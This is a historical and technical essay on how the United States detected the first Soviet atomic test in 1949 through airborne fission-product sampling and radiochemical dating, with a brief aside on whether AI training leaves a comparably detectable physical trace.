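# Airborne Fission-Product Sampling and Krypton-85 Monitoring of Soviet Nuclear Activity, and Whether AI Training Leaves a Comparable Trace

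## Why making and testing atomic bombs leaves traces in the air

Airborne detection of nuclear activity means collecting air, dust or rain and inferring from its radioactivity that someone has exploded an atomic bomb, run a reactor or separated plutonium. The United States first tried it over Germany during the Second World War and began using it to monitor the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. It provided the first evidence of the first Soviet atomic test, which took place on 29 August 1949 and which Moscow had meant to keep secret. In later decades, governments and independent scientists used a related method to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. Both methods work because splitting atomic nuclei produces radioactive fragments, whatever the design of the bomb or reactor.

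### Fission products and their decay

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two unequal pieces, called fission products, and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. One uranium nucleus may split into krypton and barium and another into strontium and xenon, so a large number of fissions produces a mixture of dozens of elements in predictable proportions. Nearly all of these atoms begin with too many neutrons to be stable. *Tracing Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Environment* (Collon, Kutschera and Lu) describes how they move toward stability through a series of beta decays. In each decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. A detector registers those electrons, or the gamma rays that often accompany them.

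The more energy a fission bomb releases, the more fission products it leaves. Releasing as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT, roughly the force of the early bombs, requires splitting about a kilogram of uranium or plutonium, which leaves nearly a kilogram of fission products.

Each kind of radioactive atom has its own half-life, the time in which half of any quantity of it decays. After two half-lives a quarter remains, after ten about a thousandth. The activity of a sample is the number of its atoms that decay each second. Physicists measure it in becquerels (one decay a second) or in the older and much larger curie (37 billion decays a second). For N atoms with half-life T in seconds,

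activity = (0.693 / T) × N

so a short half-life means a strong signal that soon fades. Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.76 years, and a gram of it has an activity of about 14 trillion becquerels, or 390 curies. A gram of xenon-133, with a half-life of about five days, is some 500 times as active, but after 100 days only a millionth of it remains, while the krypton has lost less than two percent. Field instruments usually give counts per minute instead, the decays that the detector registers, which are always fewer than the decays that occur. The amounts at issue can be very small. Collon and colleagues put the krypton-85 in present-day air at about one becquerel per cubic metre, which works out at roughly half a billion atoms.

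### How plutonium is made

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes how a reactor makes it. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which can absorb a neutron without splitting. It then becomes uranium-239, which soon decays to neptunium-239 and then to plutonium-239, the isotope bomb designers want. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, so a producer of weapon-grade plutonium takes the fuel out early. The neutrons that make the plutonium come from fission in the same fuel, so a spent fuel rod contains both plutonium and fission products, along with much unchanged uranium.

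Reprocessing extracts the plutonium from the fuel. Operators let the fuel cool while the most intense short-lived radioactivity dies away, then chop up the rods and dissolve them in nitric acid. An organic solvent draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid, and further steps separate the two. Most plants today use this process, called PUREX, but the choice of chemistry has little effect on which fission products escape. Reprocessing releases fission gas because it requires opening the rods' metal casing, which until then holds in most of the gas.

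### Particles and gases

An exploding bomb vaporises itself and anything close to it. In the spring of 1948, experts still disagreed about whether the fission products in that vapour would form particles large enough to collect at a distance. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, thought a high-altitude burst would leave particles that were too few and too small. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that the means of detecting a remote explosion existed. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston instrument firm called Tracerlab, worked out the answer after a discouraging Air Force meeting in March 1948. He spent most of the night on the calculations and concluded that the bomb's hot atoms would condense and clump together as they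 cooled. American tests in the Pacific a few weeks later confirmed this. Aircraft thousands of miles away collected enough fission products for chemists to analyse, and a microscope showed that some of the debris consisted of tiny, perfect metal spheres.

Fission-product particles stick to a paper filter when air flows through it. Rain also brings them down, so collecting rainwater from a roof in a tank can replace some of the sampling done by aeroplane.

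Krypton and xenon are noble gases, which hardly react with anything. They do not condense onto dust, they pass through filters, and rain leaves them in the air because they barely dissolve in water. Collecting them requires bottling air and separating out the gases in a laboratory.

The same chemistry determines what leaves a reprocessing plant. Most fission products stay in the acid, and filters catch nearly all of what rises from it. According to International Atomic Energy Agency figures reproduced by Schoeppner, a plant without krypton-trapping equipment routinely releases about three parts in a billion of the caesium-137 in the fuel, 8 percent of the iodine-129, and all of the krypton-85. Xenon-133 would escape just as freely, but it has normally decayed before anyone cuts the fuel rods open. Krypton-85 is therefore the gas that indicates plutonium separation, and fuel for bombs contains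 a measurable amount of it for every kilogram of plutonium. Particles are better evidence of an explosion because they carry many elements, and a chemist can learn a good deal about the bomb from the proportions.

### The search for xenon over Germany

Americans first used this reasoning to look for a German bomb. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicist Luis Alvarez how to find out whether Germany had a reactor making plutonium. Alvarez proposed looking for xenon-133, which has such a short half-life that any found in the air had to come from recent fission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits him with designing the instruments, and toward the end of the war American aircraft took air samples over Germany.

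A positive result would have been very hard to attribute to a natural source. According to Science Notes, no natural process produces certain isotopes of xenon. Collon and colleagues note that fission products in general do have a natural source, uranium in rocks that splits on its own, but this happens too rarely for aircraft sampling to detect.

The flights found no xenon, which proved much less than finding it would have. Xenon-133 falls to about a sixtieth of its original amount in a month, so the samples could reveal only reactors that had run in the previous few weeks and whose gas had escaped and drifted across the aircraft's path. A reactor still under construction would have released no xenon, and neither would a plant enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, because enrichment sorts atoms without splitting them.

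By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. Early in 1944 Groves replied that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities pointed the other way. Inspection on the ground settled the matter. Allied scientific teams followed the armies into Europe, read documents, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Even then, Groves seems to have had some doubt until the Allies held the German scientists and their uranium. The last German experimental reactor, built in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, dates from the spring of 1945 and never sustained a chain reaction. The xenon flights had therefore given the right answer, but because Germany had no working reactor to detect,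 they could not show how large a reactor they could have missed.

### Guessing at the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States could not carry out inspections on the ground in the Soviet Union. It also let its wartime organisation for atomic intelligence fall apart. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of that effort, that American officials felt no urgency about rebuilding it because they assumed they had years, perhaps decades, before the Soviets built a bomb. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996) recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that in April 1947 both Groves and Oppenheimer thought the Soviets were still ten years from success, while Naval Intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date.

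Official estimates were less relaxed but also put the first Soviet bomb too late. Northrup and Rock, writing in the CIA's classified journal about detection work in which Doyle Northrup had been a leading official, report that in December 1947 the agencies thought a bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost ruled one out before 1951. The estimate was revised in July 1948. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified papers for the National Security Archive in Washington, quotes the CIA director's memorandum to President Truman of 6 July, which said that a test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and that the most probable date was mid-1953. An inter-agency estimate of 13 July 1949 kept both dates, adding only that mid-1951 was the earliest if the Soviets were relying on a single method of making bomb material. The first Soviet bomb exploded less than seven weeks later. On 20 September,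 three weeks after the test, the CIA's Office of Research and Estimates issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Soviet security was very tight, but some intelligence got through, and the best of it concerned metallic calcium. In December 1946, a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an insider's account by Lowenhaupt, explains why this caught the attention of his section, which was then moving from the Manhattan Project to the new Central Intelligence Group. Calcium can strip the fluorine from uranium fluoride and leave uranium metal, the fuel of a plutonium-producing reactor. The calcium has to be extremely pure, because traces of elements such as boron absorb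 neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The Soviet order was for 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the entire non-atomic output of the United States was three to five tons a year.

Engineers who had left for the West brought or sold reports on the Bitterfeld operation. The Ames Laboratory in Iowa analysed samples and found the distilled calcium good enough for American reactors. A source with access to the firm's records supplied papers for three rail cars that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow that had also received uranium ore. A British agent inside the works provided monthly shipping figures, box by box. Lowenhaupt claims that by 1948 British and American intelligence knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Russians did.

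According to Burr, none of this evidence changed the estimated date because the CIA's Office of Research and Estimates, absorbed in the larger question of Soviet intentions, failed to consider what the agency's own clandestine collectors had found. But Lowenhaupt remembers the calcium data going into the 1948 and 1949 estimates as fast as his colleagues could put it together. The two accounts may describe different groups, since the estimates Lowenhaupt means came from an inter-agency committee, and the office simply repeated the committee's date. If so, Lowenhaupt's account is more troubling, because the people who used the evidence still arrived at mid-1953.

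In mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but estimates of the ore available to the Soviets allowed for only 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts trusted the ore figure and scaled down their estimate of the programme to fit. Their earliest possible date for a bomb also depended on the assumption that the first Soviet experimental reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, when it had in fact started on Christmas Day 1946. As early as June 1947, a summary by Lowenhaupt's section had taken the American pace as the worst case and concluded that the Soviets could not have a single bomb before January 1950. Looking back, Lowenhaupt calls that confidence hubris. Houghton complains more generally that many of the estimates were based on American and German experience instead of Soviet information. That criticism fits the June 1947 reasoning well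 but is too harsh on the calcium work. The analysts also did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and by Burr's account this espionage saved Moscow a year or two.

In April 1947, Lewis Strauss, a financier who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover another nation's test. Such monitoring could not predict a bomb, but it did not depend on informants or estimates of ore.

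The Soviet Union could get rid of the trace left by calcium. American plants normally used magnesium for the same job, so a bomb programme could do without calcium or learn to make its own. Distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for about a year from July 1948, and Lowenhaupt judged that this was probably because a Soviet plant had started up. A plutonium bomb programme cannot avoid making fission products, because the bomb needs a reactor, and both the reactor and the explosion work by fission. To be detected, though, the atoms must escape into the air, last until someone samples it, and stand out from the radioactivity already there. People now ask whether training large AI systems also has a physical by-product that secrecy cannot remove, because any treaty or law limiting such training would need a way to detect undeclared runs. Training leaves no fission products, but it uses electricity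 and gives off heat, and an outside observer would have to judge whether those are as hard to hide.

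## The aircraft sampling network and the alert of September 1949

When Strauss asked who was monitoring the atmosphere for foreign atomic tests, he found that nobody was. He told James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, whose wartime aide he had been. According to Invention & Technology, Forrestal replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!", but a few telephone calls confirmed that nobody was.

The idea predated Strauss's appointment. Northrup and Rock report that in September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of the Central Intelligence Group, wrote to Groves proposing continuous surveillance of the atmosphere. Groves replied at the end of December. He thought it could be done, but the instruments and procedures needed more development, and he wanted a military agency to do the work. In the spring of 1947 a committee of specialists studied the problem. It found no method ready for use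 but thought three worth developing: listening for the explosion, recording the ground tremor, and collecting the radioactive debris.

In June Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, Vandenberg's successor, estimated that a complete system would take two years. He suggested that in the meantime aircraft could start sampling the air to establish its normal level of radioactivity, and might detect a bomb if one exploded. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called two years neither acceptable nor realistic. Hillenkoetter's estimate proved fairly accurate, since even the interim network began routine operation only in the spring of 1949.

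Strauss contributed mainly by putting pressure on Forrestal. He told him that if the armed services would not do the job, the Commission would, and it would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes and hire pilots. Congress would then learn that no one had been watching. Forrestal passed the problem to General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff. On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting "atomic explosions anywhere in the world", a phrase recorded in the 16th Air Force's *Unit Fact Sheets*. Two days later the Air Force became a separate service and kept the assignment. The order provided no money and gave the work no priority, but by the end of the year the Air Force had set up the secret office that became AFOAT-1.

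### The trial at the Sandstone tests

In April and May 1948, AFOAT-1 tried out the three methods at Sandstone, a series of American bomb tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation FITZWILLIAM*, the trial was meant to collect as much scientific data as possible and test all available equipment for detecting explosions at long range.

Few experts expected the debris method to do best. Participants at the Air Force meeting in March 1948 agreed that only seismic detection showed promise, and only for explosions at ground level. Tracerlab, which would analyse the debris, had joined the programme largely by chance. In January one of its engineers was repairing equipment at an Army laboratory in New Jersey when he heard that the Army was about to buy a large quantity of radiation instruments for a purpose no one would discuss. The firm's chief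 scientist and its sales manager hurried down, worked out the purpose from conversation with the staff, and pointed out that the Army had nobody to run the instruments. Tracerlab offered to supply operators along with the instruments.

The trial was large, and some of its methods were eccentric. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, counts 466 air-sampling sorties totaling 4,944 flying hours. The Army set up more than twenty acoustic sensors, and the Air Force hung others from balloons, some launched from as far away as New Mexico and Alabama. Other teams looked for disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Two teams pointed telescopes at the Moon, hoping to see the flash reflected there.

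Most of the detection methods failed. The largest Sandstone shot, Yoke, had the force of 49,000 tons of TNT and was the most powerful explosion anyone had yet set off, but seismometers more than 500 miles away did not detect it. Ellis Johnson, the physicist who directed the trial, estimated that the chance of telling a major explosion from an earthquake was about even. Acoustic sensors picked up Yoke at 1,700 miles, but they detected Zebra, an 18,000-ton shot, only out to about 1,000 miles. Zebra was close to the size a first Soviet bomb might have, and a test in the interior of Asia could easily be more than 1,000 miles from any American listening post.

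The filters did much better, and a weather aircraft operating from the Azores, halfway round the world, collected debris from the tests. Sound and ground tremors weaken as they travel and pass a station quickly, so an instrument has one chance to record them. Debris becomes more dilute as the wind carries it, but it stays in the air for days, and a filter left in the airstream keeps accumulating it. A chemist can then check whether it came from fission. Weather observations also showed that air leaving the Soviet Union tended to move east over the Pacific, where American planes could sample it without crossing a Soviet border.

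The crews at Sandstone knew when and where to expect an explosion, but a Soviet test would come without warning. The trial also left open whether the Soviet Union could evade the filters by exploding its bomb high in the air. The Sandstone bombs all went off near the ground, so they could not fully test Henriques's calculation for such a burst.

The Navy had meanwhile built its own network, which Friedman and colleagues describe as some 75 stations with gamma-ray detectors, from Panama to the Aleutians and eastward to Bermuda. To keep the work secret, several well-known physicists ran the instruments at home. Victor Neher of the California Institute of Technology hauled a 400-pound unit into his attic. Many stations were poorly placed for the winds from Eniwetok and barely detected the Sandstone debris, so in September 1948 the Navy kept only the detectors at its own bases. Friedman and colleagues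 later thought that if the whole network had stayed in service, most of the stations in the United States would have detected the first Soviet test.

### How the flights worked

The Air Force chose to collect samples with aircraft that were already flying. Its Air Weather Service had three squadrons of B-29 bombers that had been converted for long-range weather reconnaissance, and their regular routes crossed the winds coming out of the Soviet Union. Adding filters to these flights cost much less than starting new ones, and the weather missions gave the aircraft an ordinary reason to be there. On 29 October 1948 the Research and Development Board, which coordinated the armed services' research, formally approved routine monitoring flights.

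From April 1949, two missions left Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks, Alaska, every day. One flew to the North Pole and back, and the other flew to Japan and returned the next day. With flights from other bases, the schedule included up to seven long-range sampling flights every 48 hours. Northrup and Rock put the number of personnel involved at about 1,300.

The filters measured 9 by 22 inches. Each aircraft had two samplers, which the crew pushed out through the fuselage from an unpressurised section. Gordin describes the filter as a slab of activated charcoal between wire screens, but the participants' accounts all refer to paper, a type developed to protect soldiers from chemical weapons. Crews called the device the "bug-catcher". Every three hours they had to depressurise the aircraft and put in a fresh paper, at altitudes around 18,000 feet and temperatures that could reach –60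 degrees Fahrenheit. The programme was so secret that AFOAT-1 told them only when to change the filter, not why.

Changing the paper every three hours also showed roughly where the aircraft had met radioactive air. A B-29 covered several hundred miles in that time, so a single radioactive paper could locate the contact only to within that stretch. Finding the edges of a cloud would take many more flights.

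After landing, technicians checked the papers with a Geiger counter. If a paper's radioactivity exceeded a set level, the base reported it to AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington and sent the paper to Tracerlab's new laboratory in Berkeley, California. Chemists there dissolved the paper and separated the elements.

### Alarm thresholds and false alerts

After Sandstone, AFOAT-1 set the alarm level at 100 counts per minute for aircraft filters and 300 for ground-station filters. On 1 August 1949, drawing on several months of readings, it lowered the aircraft level to 50.

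By the beginning of September 1949, the system had produced 111 alerts, an average of about two a week since interim surveillance started in August 1948. All of them were false, since the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949 and no filter picked up its debris before September. Gordin writes that readings had exceeded 50 counts per minute 111 times, but that limit had applied for only a month, so most of the alerts must have exceeded the earlier, higher limit.

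Chance variation in the counting can explain few of the false alerts. Radioactive decay is random, so two one-minute counts of the same filter will usually differ. The typical scatter is about the square root of the count, which is 7 for a count of 50 and 10 for a count of 100. A filter with a true rate of 20 counts per minute would hardly ever reach 50 by chance, and technicians could measure the rate more precisely by counting for longer. Most false alerts therefore came from real radioactivity on the paper that was unrelated to a Soviet bomb.

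Air always carries some radioactivity. Much of it comes from radon, a gas that seeps out of rock and soil and whose decay products stick to dust. AFOAT-1 attributed its alerts to volcanic eruptions, earthquakes and ordinary changes in this background. For a time, some of its own B-29s also kept returning to base with signs of radioactive contact, until someone found that they had picked up contamination while flying close to the explosions at Eniwetok.

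Choosing the threshold meant balancing the risk of missed tests against the risk of false alarms. All else equal, halving it from 100 to 50 allowed a filter to reveal a cloud half as dense, or one the aircraft had spent half as long in. That mattered because a plane on a fixed route was more likely to clip the edge of a cloud than to fly through the middle. But the lower threshold also meant that ordinary fluctuations set off more alerts, and AFOAT-1 treated every alert as a possible Soviet test until it had found another explanation. Each alert took up courier flights and laboratory time, and some called for additional sampling. After a hundred false alarms, people might also stop taking the next alert seriously.

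AFOAT-1 could set a low threshold because the Geiger count was only a first screening. The count was quick but could not distinguish bomb debris from natural radioactivity. The slower chemical analysis in Berkeley could identify particular fission products, so a false alert wasted some effort without leading anyone to accuse the Soviet Union of testing a bomb. The false alerts also gave Tracerlab's chemists practice. AFOAT-1 could not measure the chance of missing a test, because a missed test would have looked the same as no test.

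### The dispute over the budget

The Sandstone trial was funded by a loan from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss helped arrange out of leftover Manhattan Project funds, and by advances from other agencies. In August 1948, AFOAT-1 requested a budget of its own, with $30 million for research and development in that fiscal year and $13.4 million in the next.

The request went to the Research and Development Board's Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee approved work on collecting debris and some study of how to tell explosions from earthquakes. It refused further money for acoustic detection, which it considered too weak at long range and too ambiguous compared with radiochemistry. AFOAT-1 appealed, but the board backed its committee. According to Northrup and Rock, the original $30 million fell to $12 million and then to $6 million.

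Their figures come from one side of the dispute, since Northrup was AFOAT-1's technical director. The committee had some reason for its position, because Sandstone had shown that filters worked and that the other two methods mostly did not. But relying on a single method had a drawback. Analysts at first found no trace of the Soviet explosion in the acoustic or seismic records, so they could not closely determine its location, time or power. When they later rechecked the acoustic records, they found weak signals at two stations. Those signals helped a good deal in locating the explosion, which suggests that the committee had given up on acoustic detection too early.

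The Navy's method of collecting fission products was much cheaper than the Air Force's. In 1949 the Naval Research Laboratory asked for $80,000 to set up Rainbarrel, a network that would collect rainwater and test it for fission products. Friedman and colleagues, who worked on the project, contrast this with the $32 million that they say AFOAT-1 wanted for flying filters on B-29s. The comparison is unfair to the Air Force if the $32 million was essentially the $30 million request in Northrup and Rock's account, which covered research on all the methods. Gordin gives Rainbarrel's cost as $150,000, a little over a tenth of the cost of the airborne programme, which would put the airborne programme at no more than about $1.5 million. Critics objected that Rainbarrel depended on rain falling over one of its stations, but the Navy scientists say that rain always came when they needed it.

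In March 1949 Vandenberg, by then chief of staff of the Air Force, appealed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They responded by sending a memorandum to the board, which found it too vague to act on and appointed a new panel of consultants to study the programme over the summer. Meanwhile, the Committee on Atomic Energy said the money could do more good in other fields.

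The panel reported in September, when debris from the Soviet test was already crossing the Pacific. It recommended restricting the research and cutting the year's budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September the recommendation had passed up through the Pentagon, and the board had ordered a stop to further spending on long-range detection. AFOAT-1 explained what it had found, and the board's chairman, Karl Compton, reversed the order.

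The stop order could not have prevented the discovery, since AFOAT-1 already had hundreds of samples by 16 September. If the board had made the same decision in the spring, it might have weakened the network before the test. It is hard to say by how much, because the reviewers were mainly targeting the research programme and had consistently supported air sampling.

### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949, Lieutenant Robert Johnson flew a weather B-29 from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet. East of the Kamchatka peninsula, his aircraft passed through air that had left the Soviet test site five days earlier. In Alaska, a filter paper that had been exposed for three hours gave 85 counts per minute, which triggered AFOAT-1's 112th alert. Almost immediately, technicians tested another filter paper from the same flight and got 153 counts per minute.

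The first paper would not have triggered an alarm under the old limit of 100, but the second would have, so lowering the threshold gained AFOAT-1 very little time. The lower threshold would have mattered more if the aircraft had crossed only the thinnest part of the cloud.

The report reached Washington that evening. The second filter paper took three days to reach Tracerlab, and in the meantime the technicians in Alaska kept measuring the first. Most of the radioactivity that radon leaves on a filter disappears within hours, while a mixture of fission products several days old takes several more days to lose half its activity. The staff in Washington plotted each new measurement as it came in, and the curve looked increasingly like that of fresh fission products. But a chart left in the room from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and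 1953 as the most likely.

AFOAT-1 spent the Labor Day weekend working out where to send aircraft. It could not tell whether Johnson had flown through the front of a radioactive cloud or the tail of one that had already passed, so it scheduled a flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday to cover both possibilities. Before these flights could settle the question, a plane from Guam found much more radioactivity over the North Pacific. One of its filters, exposed at 10,000 feet, gave 1,000 counts per minute on Monday 5 September, twenty times the alarm level. The two special flights also found radioactivity.

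Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday, 7 September, to report that its chemists had found barium and cerium. They called again before 9 a.m. to report molybdenum. All three are fission products, and there was far too much of them for a natural source. On Thursday William Webster, who handled atomic matters for the Secretary of Defense, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the Air Force might have detected a Soviet bomb.

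The first report to the President was more cautious. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) describes a note that Hillenkoetter, by then head of the CIA, sent Truman on 9 September. It listed four possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano that had erupted in the islands north of Japan on 2 September, gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. Tracerlab's findings had already made the volcano a very unlikely cause, though it was reasonable to suspect one after so many false alerts. Either Hillenkoetter did not yet have those results or he did not trust them. A release from an atomic plant took more chemistry to rule out, because reactors also make fission products.

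By then the cloud had crossed North America. On 10 September, with Truman's permission, American officials told the British that it was about to pass north of Scotland. Alex Longair, a scientific attaché at the British Embassy in Washington, came in to receive the news, and the two governments conferred by teletype. The Americans estimated the activity of the approaching air at a quarter of a decay per minute in each cubic foot, or about one decay every seven seconds in a cubic metre. Such air is only faintly radioactive, but if a filter caught all the debris in a thousand cubic feet of it, the collected debris would produce about 250 decays a minute.

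The British had their own sampling flights, on routes called Bismuth and Nocturnal. Burr notes that the next one was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence. The British sent up extra aircraft, which found plenty of radioactive debris. The strongest British sample was about 20 times as radioactive as any they had collected from the Sandstone tests on flights of similar length and height. A British network acting alone would therefore have had a fair chance of detecting the cloud if one of its planes had been in the right place, but its schedule left days at a time without flights.

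Between 3 and 16 September, the Air Force flew 92 special missions in addition to its regular flights, covering the area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The aircraft collected more than 500 radioactive samples, of which 167 measured over 1,000 counts per minute. A single filter paper at 85 counts per minute might have had many explanations, but hundreds of radioactive samples from across half the hemisphere were very difficult to attribute to a volcano or a contaminated plane. John Manley, a senior scientist at the Commission, later recalled that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts working on the data were convinced the debris came from a bomb.

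The government still wanted an independent opinion. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, chaired a panel that included Oppenheimer, whose committee had spent a year restraining AFOAT-1's budget. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. AFOAT-1 completed its technical memorandum on 19 September, and the next day the panel wrote to Vandenberg supporting its conclusion that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Vandenberg sent both documents to the Secretary of Defense with a covering memorandum, the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949). In October, at the request of Oppenheimer and the other panel members, Bush wrote to Vandenberg again to commend the agencies for their work and say it was fortunate that the Air Force had started early.

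### Truman's announcement and what Moscow knew

On the morning of 23 September, officials met to settle the wording and timing of a public statement. Some wanted to wait a few days for a fuller chemical analysis. According to Northrup and Rock, a telephone call ended the discussion. A rumour of the test had started to spread and would be public within an hour, so the President had to announce it at once.

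In the brief *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) told the public that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He did not use the word "bomb," give a date, or indicate how the United States knew. He said the government had always taken this probability into account, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the same day that the event changed nothing in American policy. Neither mentioned that the official estimate had put the most probable date almost four years later. At a congressional hearing in October, Hillenkoetter argued that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months, which was true of its earliest possible date, mid-1950, but not of the date it had considered most likely.

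The Soviet leaders had kept the test secret because they feared that news of it would push the United States to build more weapons. In Burr's view, Truman's statement probably stunned Stalin and the Politburo, who did not know that Washington had a system for detecting tests. In their reply, they did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1947. The reaction they had feared began in January 1950, when Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. In April an inter-agency report, NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending.

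The Air Force tried hard to keep its method secret. In 1949 only people with a high security clearance and a need to know knew that AFOAT-1 had detected the test. The National Security Archive notes that the Air Force did not admit until 1975 that AFOAT-1's successor ran the detection system. But the general method was easy enough to guess. Time's article on the Soviet explosion, *Striking Twelve*, said that American aircraft patrolling the edges of the Soviet Union could have collected the radioactive dust in air filters.

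Burr, drawing on the historian David Holloway, reports that the Soviet government learned how the Americans had discovered the test from spies at the British Embassy. Burr gives no date for the leak, so it is unclear whether it was connected to the messages that passed through the embassy on 10 September. The Americans had needed British help because the cloud was moving into air that the British could reach more easily, but sharing the secret also gave Soviet intelligence another place to find it.

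The method remained useful after the secret was lost. The Soviet Union tested again in September and October 1951 and in August 1953, all above ground. The Navy kept its rainwater stations running through these tests, and American scientists worked out much of the 1953 device's design from its debris.

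## How the debris was dated and identified as a plutonium bomb

By the morning of 7 September 1949, Tracerlab's chemists knew that filter papers from the Pacific carried fission products. Reactors make the same elements, so these could have come from a reactor. But a bomb splits its atoms in about a millionth of a second, while a reactor splits them over weeks or months, so the fission products end up in different proportions. Chemists could measure those proportions to tell a bomb from a reactor and work out when the bomb had exploded.

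### From filter paper to counting card

Tracerlab had developed its procedure in a hurry for the Sandstone tests of 1948, and the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV* describes it. Technicians first wrapped the whole paper around a long Geiger tube inside a lead cylinder. If the count was at least twice the background, chemists cut the paper in half, saved one half for later work, and soaked the other in hot acid. After the first Sandstone shot, they switched from dilute acid to a mixture of concentrated nitric and hydrochloric acids, which broke up the paper completely. They filtered off the pulp, burned it, and counted the ash to see how much radioactivity the acid had missed.

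The liquid now held a mixture of fission products, each in an amount too small to see or weigh. To separate one of them, a chemist adds a few milligrams of the same element in non-radioactive form. Non-radioactive barium, for instance, settles out as a white powder when the chemist adds sulphuric acid, and the radioactive barium settles with it because the two are chemically identical. Tracerlab's chemists collected each powder on a one-inch disc of filter paper, mounted the disc on a card, covered it with cellophane, and put it under a Geiger tube with a thin mica window.

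They then had to check that the powder was pure. They could count the card repeatedly and see whether the count fell with the right half-life, 12.8 days for barium-140, but it was quicker to put aluminium sheets of increasing thickness between the card and the tube. Each radioactive isotope emits electrons up to a characteristic maximum energy, so the thickness of aluminium needed to stop them helps to identify it.

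Natural radioactivity could mislead the chemists if they analyzed a sample too soon after collection. Radon's decay products fade within hours, but a natural decay product of thorium has a half-life of 10 to 15 hours. The U.S. Air Force report therefore advised caution in interpreting a filter paper's overall decay for up to three days after collection. The three-day journey to California in September 1949 gave most of this natural radioactivity time to decay.

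The two halves of a filter paper sometimes gave counts that differed by as much as 40 percent. Tracerlab found the reason by laying papers against photographic film, which showed scattered dark spots instead of the even grey the chemists had expected. Nearly all the radioactivity was in a small number of particles, mostly spheres 2 to 45 micrometres across, so one half of a paper could easily hold more of it than the other. This made the total count unreliable, but the proportions of the elements were much less affected.

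In 1948 even the proportions were rough, because the chemists did not weigh their powders to find out how much of each element they had recovered. They described their results as semi-quantitative. Burr says that Roderick Spence, who led the radiochemistry group at Los Alamos, then helped Tracerlab improve its methods, and that by the time of the Soviet test the firm was as good at this work as the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories.

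### How the ratio of two isotopes gives a date

The simplest way to date debris uses the whole filter paper. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner had calculated that the total activity A of mixed fission products falls with the time t since fission as

A = k / t^1.2

where k is a constant. Fresh debris therefore loses activity faster than old debris, and the speed of the decline shows its age. But when the Air Force followed the Sandstone papers for 25,000 hours, nearly three years, the exponent came out at 1.0. If a paper's count takes six days to halve, an exponent of 1.2 makes the debris 7.7 days old at the start of those six days, and an exponent of 1.0 makes it 6 days old. This was good enough to show the staff in Washington that the debris was recent.

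A more precise method compares two isotopes with different half-lives. Write λ for 0.693 divided by the half-life. The activity of each isotope falls in proportion to exp(−λt), so the ratio R of the shorter-lived isotope's activity to the longer-lived one's is

R(t) = R(0) exp(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

and the time since fission is

t = ln(R(0) / R(t)) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

The chemist measures R(t). The starting ratio R(0) depends on the isotopes' half-lives and fission yields (the percentage of fissions that produce each isotope). Manhattan Project scientists had measured many of these yields, and a survey by Siegel summarized what they and others had learned by June 1946 about nearly all of the 160 radioactive fission products then known.

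Cerium-141 and cerium-144 make a convenient pair. In modern tables, 5.25 percent of plutonium-239 fissions produce cerium-141, with a half-life of 32.5 days, and 3.74 percent produce cerium-144, with a half-life of 285 days. The starting ratio of activities is

R(0) = (5.25 / 3.74) × (285 / 32.5) = 12.3

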